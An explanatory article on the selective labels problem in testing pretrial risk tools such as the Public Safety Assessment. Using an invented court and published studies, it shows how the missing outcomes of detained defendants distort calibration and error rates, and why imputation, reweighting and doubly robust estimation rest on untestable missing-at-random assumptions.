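# Selective labels in testing pretrial risk tools: the missing outcomes of detained defendants and the limits of imputation

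## How risk tools are tested and why detained defendants have no outcome

A pretrial risk tool is a statistical formula that estimates how likely a person is to miss a court date or be arrested again if a judge releases them while their criminal case is pending. Courts across the United States use such tools to advise judges. According to a 2019 count by the Pretrial Justice Institute, an advocacy group, more than 60% of the US population lived in jurisdictions that used one (cited in Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*).

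The obvious way to test a pretrial risk tool is to compare its predictions with what defendants went on to do. This is easy for released defendants, but a defendant who spends the whole case in jail has no real chance to skip court or commit a burglary, so there is no outcome to compare with the prediction. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, "label" being the machine-learning word for a recorded outcome. The problem would be minor if judges detained people at random, but they try to detain risky defendants, the same people the tool is meant to identify.

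### The pretrial decision

Soon after an arrest, a defendant has a hearing called the first appearance, where a judge decides whether to release the defendant until the case ends and, if so, on what conditions (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020). The judge does not decide guilt at this hearing. The mildest option is release on a promise to return to court. The judge can also attach conditions such as supervision, set money bail, or order detention.

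The law presumes these people innocent, so jailing them before trial needs a justification. Pretrial detention is nonetheless very common. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) reports that more than two-thirds of the US jail population is in pretrial detention.

Judges ordinarily weigh the risks that a defendant will fail to appear in court or commit a new crime before the case ends. Iowa's statute covers both risks, while New York's focuses on failure to appear. The term "pretrial misconduct" covers both failing to appear and being rearrested before the case ends, but many studies count only one of the two.

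When a judge sets money bail, the defendant's release also depends on whether the bail is paid. *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) reports that judges in one jurisdiction released 69% of defendants on their own recognizance, meaning on a promise and without payment. They set bail for the other 31%, and only 45% of that group got out. So about 17% of all defendants (55% of 31%) stayed in jail, many of them because they could not pay. "Released" therefore has to cover anyone who is free for at least part of the time before the case ends, however they got out, and "detained" covers people who stay in jail until it ends.

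Local rules also help determine which defendants are released, and therefore whose conduct is recorded. Harris County, Texas, which contains most of Houston, has had a cashless bail policy for misdemeanors since a 2019 settlement. In October 2026, *Harris County's cashless bail policy for misdemeanors upheld* (Nguyen, 2026) reported that the policy had survived a legal challenge.

### What a risk tool takes in and puts out

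The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a good example because its whole formula is public. *How the PSA Works*, from APPR, the project that supports courts in using the tool, lists nine inputs: the defendant's age at arrest, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was pending, earlier misdemeanor, felony and violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed court dates, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. Points for these inputs are added up separately to predict failure to appear (four inputs), a new arrest (seven) and a new violent arrest (five).

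The first two totals become scores from 1 to 6, with higher numbers meaning more risk. The third becomes a "violence flag" that is either present or absent. Each court system writes its own table, the Release Conditions Matrix, which matches scores to suggested conditions of release. The judge can ignore the suggestion.

APPR counts a missed hearing as a failure to appear only if the court responded with a warrant or something similar. Its definition of a new arrest includes arrests by citation or summons, where the police never take the person into custody.

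All nine inputs come from the charge sheet, the criminal record and the defendant's date of birth. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, point out that a judge may learn things at the hearing that no dataset contains, such as family circumstances. This unrecorded information matters a great deal for testing a tool because it affects who goes to jail, and therefore who has an outcome.

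### Scoring a tool against what people did

In an invented example, a court has 1,000 defendants and a tool that sorts them into three score bands, treating everyone in a band as having the same score. The judges release 740 of the defendants.

| Score band (invented court) | Defendants | Detained | Released | Released, with misconduct | Misconduct rate among released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 50 | 450 | 45 | 10% |
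| Medium | 300 | 90 | 210 | 42 | 20% |
| High | 200 | 120 | 80 | 32 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 260 | 740 | 119 | 16.1% |

A tool is calibrated if the misconduct rate it predicts at each score matches the actual rate. If the makers of this invented tool had predicted rates of 10%, 20% and 40% for the three bands, it would be perfectly calibrated on the released defendants. If only 20% of the released defendants in the high band had committed misconduct, the predicted rate of 40% would have been twice the actual rate.

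Calibration concerns the predictions themselves. Error rates concern what happens once somebody draws a line and treats everyone above it as high risk. Let the invented tool flag the high band and nobody else. The true positive rate is the share of people who would commit misconduct whom the tool flags. Among the released, 119 people committed misconduct and 32 of them were in the high band:

32 / 119 = 26.9%

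The false positive rate is the share of people who would not commit misconduct whom the tool flags anyway. Among the released, 740 − 119 = 621 people stayed out of trouble, and 80 − 32 = 48 of them were in the high band:

48 / 621 = 7.7%

Moving the line changes both rates. If the tool also flagged the medium band, it would catch more of the misconduct but flag more people who would not have committed any. The AUC (area under the curve) does not require choosing a line. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person with misconduct has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without, counting a tie as half. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking.

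In the invented court there are 119 × 621 = 73,899 ways to pair a released person who committed misconduct with one who did not. The person who committed misconduct is in the higher band in 35,346 of those pairs, and the two share a band in another 26,817. Counting each tie as half gives (35,346 + 13,408.5) / 73,899, or about 0.66.

An evaluator who stopped there would report a well-calibrated tool of middling accuracy. The tool misses nearly three-quarters of the people who go on to commit misconduct, but it rarely flags anyone who doesn't. These figures are correct, but they cover only 740 of the court's 1,000 defendants.

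### The outcomes that nobody recorded

The problem has an exact form. For each defendant, let D equal 1 if the defendant is released and 0 if the defendant is detained. Let Y\* be the would-be outcome: 1 if the person would commit misconduct when released, 0 if not. Every defendant has a Y\*, including those who never leave jail, in the same way that a glass on a shelf would or would not break if it fell. The court's records do not hold Y\*. They hold

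Y = D × Y\*

The recorded outcome, D × Y\*, equals the would-be outcome Y\* for a released defendant (D = 1) and 0 for a detained defendant (D = 0), whatever Y\* was. Other papers use the same setup with different letters. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), for example, uses Z instead of D for the selection indicator.

A detained defendant's record often contains a zero instead of a blank, and the zero looks like good behaviour. Steging and Zbiegień studied failure to appear in 90,732 Pennsylvania court cases from January 2016 to June 2020. Where the court had denied bail, only 0.01% of cases ended in a failure to appear, typically because of something extreme such as an escape or a death. Where the defendant had paid none or only part of the bail, 99.3% of cases ended in an appearance, because jail staff brought the defendants to court.

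In the invented court, an analyst who treated the zeros as real outcomes would divide by all defendants and get misconduct rates of 9% in the low band (45 of 500), 14% in the medium band and 16% in the high band (32 of 200). The tool's bands ran from 10% to 40%, but with these rates it would seem barely able to distinguish defendants by risk. The range shrinks only because the judges detained most of the high band and the analyst counted each detention as a success.

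Careful researchers therefore drop the detained defendants or treat their outcomes as unknown. This avoids false zeros, but which outcomes are recorded still depends on earlier human decisions, so the cases with outcomes are not a random sample of all cases. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this difficulty its name, with bail as the leading example. It also proposed a way around it, called contraction, which uses the fact that some judges release more people than others. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) raised the same difficulty as an obstacle to comparing an algorithm with judges.

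Missing outcomes affect how people build risk tools as well as how they test them. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) note that conventional pretrial algorithms are trained only on the misconduct of released defendants. A tool built and tested only on released defendants can look fine at both stages because both leave out detained defendants.

The problem also arises outside courts. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a small-loans company that wanted to know whether a model could improve on its loan officers. The repayment record showed who was right when the officers had approved a loan that the model would have refused. When the officers had refused a loan that the model would have approved, there was no repayment record to check. Bail data have the same one-sided gap. Suppose the invented court let the tool make its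 decisions and detained only the high band. The tool would detain 80 people whom the judges released, and their outcomes are on file. It would also release 140 people whom the judges detained, 50 from the low band and 90 from the medium, and there is no record of what they would have done if released.

### Why neither error rate describes the invented court

Here is the invented court again, this time with a column for what is missing.

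| Invented court | Released, misconduct | Released, no misconduct | Detained, would-be outcome unknown | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (high band) | 32 | 48 | 120 | 200 |
| Not flagged (low and medium) | 87 | 573 | 140 | 800 |
| All | 119 | 621 | 260 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate for all 1,000 defendants needs the number of people in the whole court who would commit misconduct, and the number of those whom the tool flags. Write h for the unknown number of would-be offenders among the 120 detained people in the high band, and u for the unknown number among the 140 detained people in the other two. Then the rates that an evaluator wants are

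true positive rate = (32 + h) / (119 + h + u)

false positive rate = (168 − h) / (881 − h − u)

where 168 is the 48 released people plus all 120 detained people in the high band, and 881 is 621 plus 260. The released-only figures of 26.9% and 7.7% come from leaving the detained people out of every term.

The two published rates can't both be right for the whole court, whatever the detained defendants would have done if released. Let T be the number of defendants, out of 1,000, who would commit misconduct if released. If both rates held, the tool would flag 26.9% of those T people and 7.7% of the other 1,000 − T. T can be at most 379, which is the 119 known cases plus all 260 detained defendants. Even then the tool would flag about 102 + 48 = 150 people, but it flags 200. For the tool to flag 200, T would have to be about 640, which is more than the maximum of 379.

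The cause, shown in the table, is that the judges detained 60% of the people the tool flagged but only 17.5% of the people it did not. Flagged people make up a fifth of the court's defendants but only 10.8% of the people in the test. When most flagged people drop out of a test, both error rates tend to come out low, and the tool appears to flag people less often than it does. This distortion grows as the judges' decisions agree more closely with the tool's flags.

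Calibration and AUC are both calculated without the outcomes of detained defendants. The 40% misconduct rate in the high band comes from the 80 people out of 200 who were released. If judges detained the riskiest people, the other 120 would have had a rate above 40%. If judges mostly detained people who could not pay bail, the rate might have been about the same. The table doesn't show which is true. Analysts usually impute the missing outcomes from those of released people with the same score. Less often, they report bounds, the lowest and highest values that fit the data.

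The judges' own decisions are a little easier to evaluate than the tool. The share of would-be offenders whom the judges released has a known numerator, the 119 people who were released and committed misconduct. As *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) observes of New York City's bail judges, the only unknown is the misconduct rate that would follow if everyone were released. For the tool's true positive rate, both the numerator and the denominator include detained people whose outcomes nobody observed.

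### Lost files, label bias and changed populations

People new to selective labels often mistake the problem for one of the more familiar data defects, but the remedies for those defects do not work here.

If the invented court had released everybody and a flood had then destroyed 260 files at random, about 52 of the lost files would have come from the high band, which holds a fifth of the defendants. The remaining 740 files would be roughly representative of the whole court, so error rates calculated from them would be a bit noisy but not skewed in any particular direction. Detention removed 120 people from the high band, more than twice as many, which makes the gap selective rather than random.

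In an intermediate case, which statisticians call missing at random, detention is unrelated to the would-be outcome among people who are alike in the recorded data. Despite the name, judges could detain far more people from the high band than from the low, so long as the people they detained within each band were no riskier than the ones they released. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) treats selective labels as a special case of missing data. If the recorded facts account for the selection, the outcomes are missing at random and standard corrections apply. In bail cases the recorded facts may not account for it, because judges can also respond to what they see and hear at the hearing.

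Label bias is a separate problem that affects recorded outcomes. Many crimes lead to no arrest, and police arrest some people who have done nothing. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, use the term for cases where the recorded outcome differs systematically from the true one. They cite research in Seattle which found that the concentration of police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for white people doing the same.

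Their own result is a surprising one. Adding a defendant's neighbourhood to a model can make it better at predicting arrests and worse at predicting crime. Picture two people with identical arrest records, one of whom lives where the police are everywhere. It takes fewer offences to build up that record in the heavily policed area, so the person who lives there has probably offended less. Yet the model gives that person the higher score, and as a forecast of arrests the score is correct. (This holds when neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour itself. Where it has a strong effect, the extra information helps.)

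Label bias would remain even if the invented court released every defendant and so observed all 260 missing outcomes. A complete and accurate record of every crime in the county would remove label bias, but it would not show what the detained defendants would have done if released. Failure to appear is less subject to label bias than rearrest because the court itself sees who is absent, though the PSA's definition does not count a missed hearing that the judge does not act on.

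The third source of confusion is a change of population between testing and use. A tool tested on one county's defendants may do badly in another county, or in the same one ten years later. Rambachan and Ludwig's New York City cases run from November 2008 to November 2013, and in 2019 the state changed the conditions under which judges can set bail, so they leave open how far their findings carry over. This problem can arise even when every outcome is known. It is separate from selective labels, which would affect a test even if it used the same court and defendants as the tool's daily work. Evaluations often face both problems at once, and *Beyond the Training Distribution* argues that they need a procedure that corrects for the two together.

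The problems of missing outcomes and changed populations overlap in practice. When a court adopts a more lenient rule, it starts to release the kinds of people it used to detain. These people are new to the test data because of that earlier detention.

### Why more records of the same kind do not help

Pretrial datasets are large, but they show whether a defendant failed to appear or was rearrested only if the judge chose release. A larger sample would therefore not supply the missing outcomes of detained defendants. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County’s Public Safety Assessment*, an evaluation of the tool in New Mexico's most populous county, reports that the philanthropy Arnold Ventures built the PSA from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions. Rambachan and Ludwig began with 1,460,462 New York City arrests, of which 758,027 led to a pretrial release decision, and kept 569,265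 for their main sample.

More data does make it easier to estimate misconduct rates for defendants who share the same recorded facts. Even if the two researchers had reduced each fact to a yes or a no, their half-million cases would have split into 134,062 distinct combinations, with about four cases in each. That is too few to estimate a misconduct rate, and ten times the data would ease the problem.

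A larger sample would not supply the missing outcomes of detained defendants. If the invented court had 100,000 defendants instead of 1,000, and the same judges with the same habits, the 40% misconduct rate among released people in the high band would be based on 8,000 people instead of 80. Its margin of error would shrink from about 11 percentage points either way to about one. But the number of detained people in that band would also grow, from 120 to 12,000, and they would still make up 60% of it. The true positive rate calculated from released people alone would still be 26.9%, and the false positive rate would still be 7.7%. Narrower margins of error would make these rates look more trustworthy, but they would still be wrong and impossible to reconcile with the number of people the tool flags.

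The problem can be worse when a tool is retrained on data that its own predictions helped select. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies a decision-maker who publishes a model, sees outcomes only for the people whom the model accepts, and retrains on those outcomes. The goal is a stable model, which still fits the population best after people have reacted to it. The paper gives an example in which retraining only on accepted people produces a model arbitrarily far from the stable one.

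A similar problem occurs in medicine. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with neurological patients whose chance of recovery nobody observes because of earlier treatment decisions. It warns that scoring a model only on patients with known outcomes can bias the result, and it uses expert guesses for the rest. A court could also ask experts to guess, but the obvious experts on what a detained defendant would have done are judges, and the outcome is missing because a judge made such a guess. Outcomes for the kind of people judges detain have to come from a court that was required to release them or from a more lenient judge in the same courthouse.

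## Filling in the missing outcomes from released defendants

The usual way to estimate the missing outcomes is same-score imputation, which gives each detained defendant the misconduct rate of released defendants with the same score. This method takes one multiplication per score band and corrects a real distortion in figures based only on released defendants. However, it assumes that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score, which records of released defendants cannot confirm.

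### Same-score imputation in the invented court

Each of the invented court's 260 detained defendants now gets the rate of the released people in the same band.

| Score band (invented court) | Detained | Rate among released | Imputed misconduct, detained | Recorded misconduct, released | Total | Rate for the whole band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 10% | 5 | 45 | 50 | 10% |
| Medium | 90 | 20% | 18 | 42 | 60 | 20% |
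| High | 120 | 40% | 48 | 32 | 80 | 40% |
| All | 260 | 16.1% | 71 | 119 | 190 | 19.0% |

Each of the 120 detained people in the high band counts as 0.4 of a person with misconduct and 0.6 of a person without, so nobody has to decide which 48 of them would have committed misconduct.

The two unknowns in the error-rate formulas now have values. The 48 imputed cases in the high band are h, and the 5 + 18 = 23 in the other two bands are u:

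true positive rate = (32 + 48) / (119 + 48 + 23) = 80 / 190 = 42.1%

false positive rate = (168 − 48) / (881 − 48 − 23) = 120 / 810 = 14.8%

The released-only figures were 26.9% and 7.7%. With the imputed outcomes included, the tool flags a larger share of the people who would commit misconduct, but also nearly twice as large a share of those who would not. The AUC rises slightly, from 0.66 to 0.69.

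These changes all come from restoring the mix of scores. Flagged people made up 10.8% of the released group but make up 20% of the court, and imputation restores them to that share, which raises the overall misconduct rate from 16.1% to 19.0%. It also removes the contradiction between the error rates calculated from released defendants alone. With imputation, the tool flags 42.1% of the 190 people with observed or imputed misconduct (80 people) and 14.8% of the other 810 (120 people), which add up to the 200 people it flags in total.

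### Why the imputed calibration cannot fail

The last column of the table has the same three rates as the third, and this is no accident. Take any band with N defendants, of whom the judges released R, and let M of the released people commit misconduct. The released rate is M/R. Imputation gives each of the N − R detained people that rate, so the rate for the whole band is

[M + (N − R) × M/R] / N = (M/R) × [R + (N − R)] / N = M/R

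The detained people have dropped out. Whatever they would have done, the band's rate comes out equal to the released rate.

Suppose 72 of the 120 detained people (60%) in the invented high band would have committed misconduct. The true rate for the band would be (32 + 72) / 200 = 52%, and a tool that predicted 40% would understate the risk by 12 percentage points. The imputed table would still show a predicted rate of 40% next to an "actual" rate of 40%.

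A calibration check on imputed data can only show errors that were already visible among released defendants. If the tool had predicted 30% for the high band, the check would show the same ten-point gap before and after imputation. If an evaluator reports good calibration among released defendants and then among all defendants after imputation, the second result adds no evidence.

The second report may even look more precise than the first. An analyst who treats the 120 imputed outcomes in the high band as observations has 200 people instead of 80, so the margin of error shrinks from about 11 percentage points to about 7, even though the imputation added no new information.

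Imputation changes the error rates and the AUC, but anyone could calculate the new values from the number of defendants in each band and the three rates for released defendants. The calculation uses no information about how detained defendants behave, so the new values are not a fresh test of the tool.

What the method needs is that, at every score s,

P(Y\* = 1 | score s, detained) = P(Y\* = 1 | score s, released)

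This is the missing-at-random assumption, conditional only on the score. Judges violate it whenever they detain the riskier people within a score band, which the law asks them to try to do.

### Matching on every recorded fact

Some of this trouble has a remedy. A score is a summary, and court records often contain facts that the tool ignores but judges can see. Suppose the invented court also records who was on probation at the time of arrest, that the tool takes no account of it, and that the high band divides like this:

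| High band (invented court) | Defendants | Detained | Released | Released, with misconduct | Misconduct rate among released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On probation | 100 | 80 | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| Not on probation | 100 | 40 | 60 | 18 | 30% |
| All | 200 | 120 | 80 | 32 | 40% |

Same-score imputation assigns all 120 detained people a rate of 40%. Matching on probation as well assigns 80 of them a rate of 70% and the other 40 a rate of 30%, so the imputed number of cases is 56 + 12 = 68 instead of 48. The rate for the whole band becomes (32 + 68) / 200 = 50%. The true positive rate rises again, to 100 / 210 = 47.6%, and the false positive rate falls to 100 / 790 = 12.7%.

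The 40% was too low because only a quarter of the released people in the band were on probation, compared with two-thirds of the detained people. The missing-at-random assumption can therefore hold among people who match on every recorded fact but fail among people who have the same score.

The finer match also makes it possible for the tool to fail the calibration check. The tool predicted a rate of 40% for the high band, but the imputed rate is now 50%, an error that the released defendants' records could not reveal when sorted only by score. The imputation is still circular at this finer level, because the 70% and 30% rates come from released defendants and the data cannot show whether they match what detained people on probation would have done.

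Matching on more facts quickly leaves few people to compare. Even with half a million New York City cases, Rambachan and Ludwig had only about four for each combination of recorded facts, and some of those involved detained defendants. An analyst who wants to use all the facts needs a model that pools information across similar people.

### A model trained on released cases

The standard way to pool is to train a model on released defendants to predict misconduct from everything in the record, then apply it to detained defendants. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2020) works out what must be true for this to give the right answer. The paper studies a child welfare hotline, where call workers decide whether to investigate a family, but its argument also applies to bail. It defines the true positive rate, false positive rate and calibration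 by what would happen under one baseline decision. For a bail tool that baseline is release, so the definitions match those used for the whole invented court.

They warn against testing a tool only on the cases that received the baseline decision, which can even make the tool look worse than it is. In child welfare, call workers are more likely to investigate when the alleged perpetrator has a history of abuse, and a long history gives a model more information. A model may therefore separate high and low risks better among the investigated families than among the families whose outcomes under the baseline are recorded.

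Their method needs three assumptions. The first is that one person's decision does not change another person's outcome. Bail could violate this if friends commit crimes together, because jailing one of them changes what the others do. This is less of a worry for missed court dates. The second is that the record contains everything that influences both the decision and the would-be outcome. This assumption is known as missing at random, though Coston and colleagues call it exchangeability and economists call it selection on observables. Coston and colleagues say that no data can test it, but they think it may be reasonable for the hotline because the recorded variables cover most of what call workers use.

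That argument is about how call workers do their job, so it has to be made again for each kind of decision. A bail judge, for example, sees the defendant in the courtroom, while a call worker decides from a phone call and a database.

The third assumption is that everyone has some chance of the baseline decision. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that this rarely holds where people's predictions decide which outcomes get recorded. In New Hampshire, for example, a defendant arrested for murder or for an alleged violation of a domestic violence protective order may be ineligible for release before trial. If no such defendant is released, a model trained on released defendants has no such cases in its training data, and its predictions for them extrapolate from patterns among other people.

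This failure is hard to notice because the model can do well on every case with a known outcome. De-Arteaga and colleagues demonstrated it with 83,311 referrals to the child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, from 2010 to 2014. The outcome was whether the authorities removed the child from home within two years of a call that workers had chosen to follow up. In one experiment, the researchers altered the data so that a large group of calls never got a follow-up and never led to a removal. A model trained only on the followed-up calls predicted poorly for that group, though it looked accurate on the followed-up calls.

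Coston and colleagues suggest dropping defendants who are almost never released, because the decision in their cases is nearly certain anyway. A court could do that for defendants whom the law bars from release, since judges don't need a score for them. De-Arteaga and colleagues instead suggest filling in the missing outcomes with the experts' verdict. When a model of past decisions puts the chance of a recorded outcome below a threshold (5% in their experiments), they treat the human prediction as correct.

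In bail, this means assuming that defendants whom judges almost always detain would have committed misconduct. That seems too generous to judges. They may detain someone charged with murder because the charge is so serious, even though that person might well have attended every hearing. The researchers do say that their method applies only where consistent decisions reflect expertise. In the real hotline data, this assumption made little difference because few calls were almost certain to be turned away.

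### Reweighting

Another approach leaves the detained defendants' outcomes blank and makes the released ones count for more. If judges release 40% of some group, each released member stands in for 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 people. In the invented court the release rates are 90%, 70% and 40%, so the weighted count of misconduct is

45 / 0.9 + 42 / 0.7 + 32 / 0.4 = 50 + 60 + 80 = 190

This total and the error rates match those from imputation. When the groups are simple bands, reweighting and imputation are the same calculation in a different order. When there are many recorded facts, their results can differ, because imputation then needs a model of misconduct and reweighting needs a model of the judges' decisions. The model of the judges' decisions is easier to check, since the records show whom they released and whom they detained.

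Reweighting gives unstable estimates when judges release few defendants of a certain kind. If they release only 2%, each released defendant stands in for 50 people, and one missed court date counts as 50. If they release none, there is nobody to reweight. The method also still assumes that outcomes are missing at random, so a weight of 2.5 is right only if the released person resembles the 1.5 detained people whom the weight adds.

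### Doubly robust estimation

Doubly robust estimation combines the two models. Let m be the misconduct rate that the first model predicts for a defendant with given recorded facts, and p the chance of release from the second. The estimate for each defendant is

m + (D / p) × (Y − m)

where D and Y stand for release and the recorded outcome, as before. A detained defendant has D = 0 and simply gets the prediction m. A released defendant gets the prediction plus a correction for how wrong it was, scaled up to cover the detained people whom that defendant represents. Adding up the estimates over all defendants gives the expected number of people who would commit misconduct. Adding them up over flagged people only gives the top half of the true positive rate.

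The method is called "doubly" robust because its estimate can be right if either the misconduct model or the release model is right. The invented court illustrates this with a deliberately bad version of each model. The bad misconduct model predicts a 20% chance of misconduct for every defendant, and the bad release model gives every defendant a 74% chance of release, the court's average.

| Models used (invented court) | Estimated number who would commit misconduct |
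|---|---|
| Both models correct for each band | 190 |
| Bad misconduct model, correct release model | 190 |
| Correct misconduct model, bad release model | 190 |
| Both models bad | 161 |

In the second row, the predictions alone add up to 200. The correction subtracts 50 in the low band, where released people did better than the 20% predicted, and adds 40 in the high band, where they did worse, so the total is 190. In the third row, the predictions are already right for each band, so the errors among released people cancel out and the bad weights don't affect the total.

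With real data, neither model is exactly right. But the error left after combining them depends on the product of the two models' errors, so two moderately good models can give a very good estimate.

The second chance protects only against mistakes in the models. Both models learn from recorded facts, so both fail when a judge responds to something unrecorded. If 60% of the detained people in the high band would have committed misconduct, instead of the 40% seen among the released, the right total is 214 and the first three rows are all wrong by the same amount. Coston and colleagues list the requirement that judges not rely on such unrecorded information, but a reader who sees "doubly robust" in an abstract could easily think that the missing outcomes are no longer a problem.

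### Correcting for a changed population as well

A court often wants to know how well a tool will perform in a place with different defendants and no recorded outcomes. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) extends doubly robust estimation to this case. It uses data from a source population, where past decisions determined which outcomes were recorded, and a target population, where only the inputs are known.

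The extension adds a second weight. A neighbouring court, also invented, has 300 defendants in the low band, 300 in the medium and 400 in the high. A released high-band defendant counts for 2.5 people in the original court, but for 5 in the neighbour's estimate because the neighbour has twice as many high-band defendants. The 32 recorded cases of misconduct in the high band become 160, the 42 in the medium band become 60, and the 45 in the low band become 30. The estimate for the neighbour is 250 cases, a rate of 25%. The full method adds a misconduct model and a correction, as before.

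Using data from another place also adds assumptions. People with the same recorded facts must behave the same way in both places, and the source must contain enough people like those in the target. Neither the equal-behaviour assumption nor missing at random can be tested directly. For example, a county with good buses and text-message reminders could have fewer missed hearings at every score than a county without them, and the method would not detect the difference.

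The experiments used intensive-care records from US hospitals, with a model trained at one hospital and evaluated for three others whose patients differed in age and ethnicity. Because the true outcomes are normally unknown, the first experiment used real patient data with simulated outcomes, and made outcomes more likely to be missing for older patients. The combined method had the least bias at all three hospitals. Methods that corrected for only one of the two problems could be substantially biased. The combined method's advantage in total error was smaller. At each of two hospitals, one of the simpler methods did about as well, and at the third the results were too uncertain to rank the methods.

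Another experiment deliberately violated the assumptions by letting a hidden variable influence both the outcome and whether it was recorded. Every method became more biased as that variable's influence grew. The combined method was among the best under mild and moderate violations, but severe violations degraded all the methods. This is somewhat reassuring for bail evaluations where the violations are mild or moderate. To tell how severe they are, an evaluator would need to know how much judges rely on unrecorded information.

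### The New York simulation

Kleinberg and colleagues used imputation to ask what would happen if New York City's judges had followed an algorithm's ranking of defendants by risk. This is a more ambitious question than whether a tool's scores are accurate. The figures here are from the study's 2017 working paper.

"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" starts from the same 758,027 cases that Rambachan and Ludwig later used, sets aside 203,338 for a final check, and works with the remaining 554,689. Judges had released 73.6% of defendants. Of those released, 15.2% failed to appear in court and 25.8% were rearrested before their case ended.

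The word "crime" needs care in this study. Because New York's bail law focuses on failure to appear, the researchers trained their algorithm to predict that alone, and then used "crime" as shorthand for it. The headline reduction in crime is a reduction in missed court dates. (They also checked rearrests, which fell by a smaller 11.1% under the same ranking.)

They split the cases at random into three parts. They used the first 40% to train a model made of many small decision trees to predict failure to appear from released defendants' age, current charge and criminal record. They used the second 40% for imputation, training a separate model to make the same prediction with data from different released defendants. They used the last 20%, or 110,938 cases, for testing.

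In the test set, the researchers ranked every defendant by the first model's prediction and simulated releasing them, starting with those predicted to be safest, until they reached a chosen release rate. Among those released in the simulation, they used the recorded outcome for people the judges had also released and the outcome imputed by the second model for people the judges had detained.

Using a separate imputation set keeps chance errors in the first model from making its results look better than they are. Suppose that by chance the released 19-year-olds in the training data missed unusually few hearings. The first model would rate 19-year-olds as safe, and the simulation would release more of them. If that model also filled in their missing outcomes, it would repeat its error and undercount their missed hearings. A second model, trained on other people, does not share that error. But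 both models learned only from people whom judges chose to release, so if those people were safer than their records suggest, both models are too optimistic about detained defendants.

With the release rate held at the judges' 73.6%, simulated missed court dates fell by 24.7%, from 11.3% of all defendants to about 8.5%. With missed court dates held constant, the share of defendants in jail fell from 26.4% to 15.4%, a drop of about 42%. Both figures assume judges follow the algorithm every time.

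The researchers repeated the exercise on 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties, where "crime" meant either failure to appear or rearrest. The gains were smaller: 18.8% less crime at the same release rate, or 24.5% fewer people in jail at the same crime rate.

### Which part of the gain depends on imputation

Only the people the algorithm would newly release need imputed outcomes, since the records already include outcomes for those it would newly jail. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore tried to work out how much of the gain came from each group.

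They treated the change as a series of swaps, each exchanging the riskiest released person for the least risky jailed one. They then split each swap into a jailing step, where a high-risk person goes to jail and someone of average risk comes out, and a release step, where a low-risk person comes out and someone of average risk goes in. Most of the gain came from the jailing steps. Partway through the series, the algorithm was even releasing people of above-average risk, because jailing the riskiest people still more than offset the added risk.

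The evidence for the jailing steps is solid because it comes from observed missed hearings. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear.

However, the decomposition is less conclusive than it seems. Keeping the release rate the same requires releasing one jailed defendant for each additional defendant jailed. The jailing step assumes that the defendants released in exchange have average risk, but jailed defendants with good scores might be riskier than that.

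We can use the invented court to see how much risk the plan could tolerate. Suppose the tool detains 260 people, as many as the judges did. These are all 200 people in the high band and 60 of the 90 people in the medium band whom the judges had detained. Or suppose it detains only the 200 people in the high band.

| Who decides (invented court) | Detained | Recorded misconduct | Imputed misconduct | Total |
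|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judges | 260 | 119 | 0 | 119 |
| The tool, detaining as many people | 260 | 87 | 11 | 98 |
| The tool, detaining the high band only | 200 | 87 | 23 | 110 |

Both versions of the tool's plan jail the 80 high-band people whom the judges released, which prevents 32 recorded cases of misconduct. The first version releases 80 people whom the judges detained, with an imputed misconduct rate of 11 / 80, or about 14%. The true rate would have to reach 32 / 80, or 40%, to erase the gain, so the plan would still reduce misconduct even if the imputed rate were much too low.

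The second version releases 140 people, with an imputed rate of 23 / 140, or about 16%. A modest error in that rate would eliminate the gain, which falls to zero if the true rate is 32 / 140, or about 23%.

The same logic applies to New York. A plan that shrinks the jail population has to release more of the people whom judges detained than a plan that keeps it the same size, so the 42% figure, which reformers probably prefer to quote, depends more on imputed outcomes than the 24.7% figure does. Besides imputing outcomes, Kleinberg and colleagues compared strict judges with lenient ones and recalculated the gains under much more pessimistic assumptions about detained defendants.

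### Reject inference in lending

Lenders have had this problem for decades, because they never learn whether the applicants they turned down would have repaid. Credit-scoring specialists call attempts to fill in those outcomes reject inference, and *Can reject inference ever work?* (Hand and Henley, 1993) sorted the methods into three classes.

One class of methods builds a model on accepted applicants and extends it to rejected ones, which is the same idea as training a misconduct model on released defendants. Another uses the distribution of the rejected applicants' known characteristics, such as income, age and score. Hand and Henley's firmest conclusion was that this information cannot help unless the analyst adds further assumptions.

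In the invented court, for example, the analyst knows from the records that 120 detained people are in the high band, but not what their outcomes would have been. The 40% rate used to fill in those outcomes comes from the missing-at-random assumption, and a different assumption would give a different rate. Retraining the tool on all 1,000 defendants, with the imputed outcomes included, gives the same rates of 10%, 20% and 40%.

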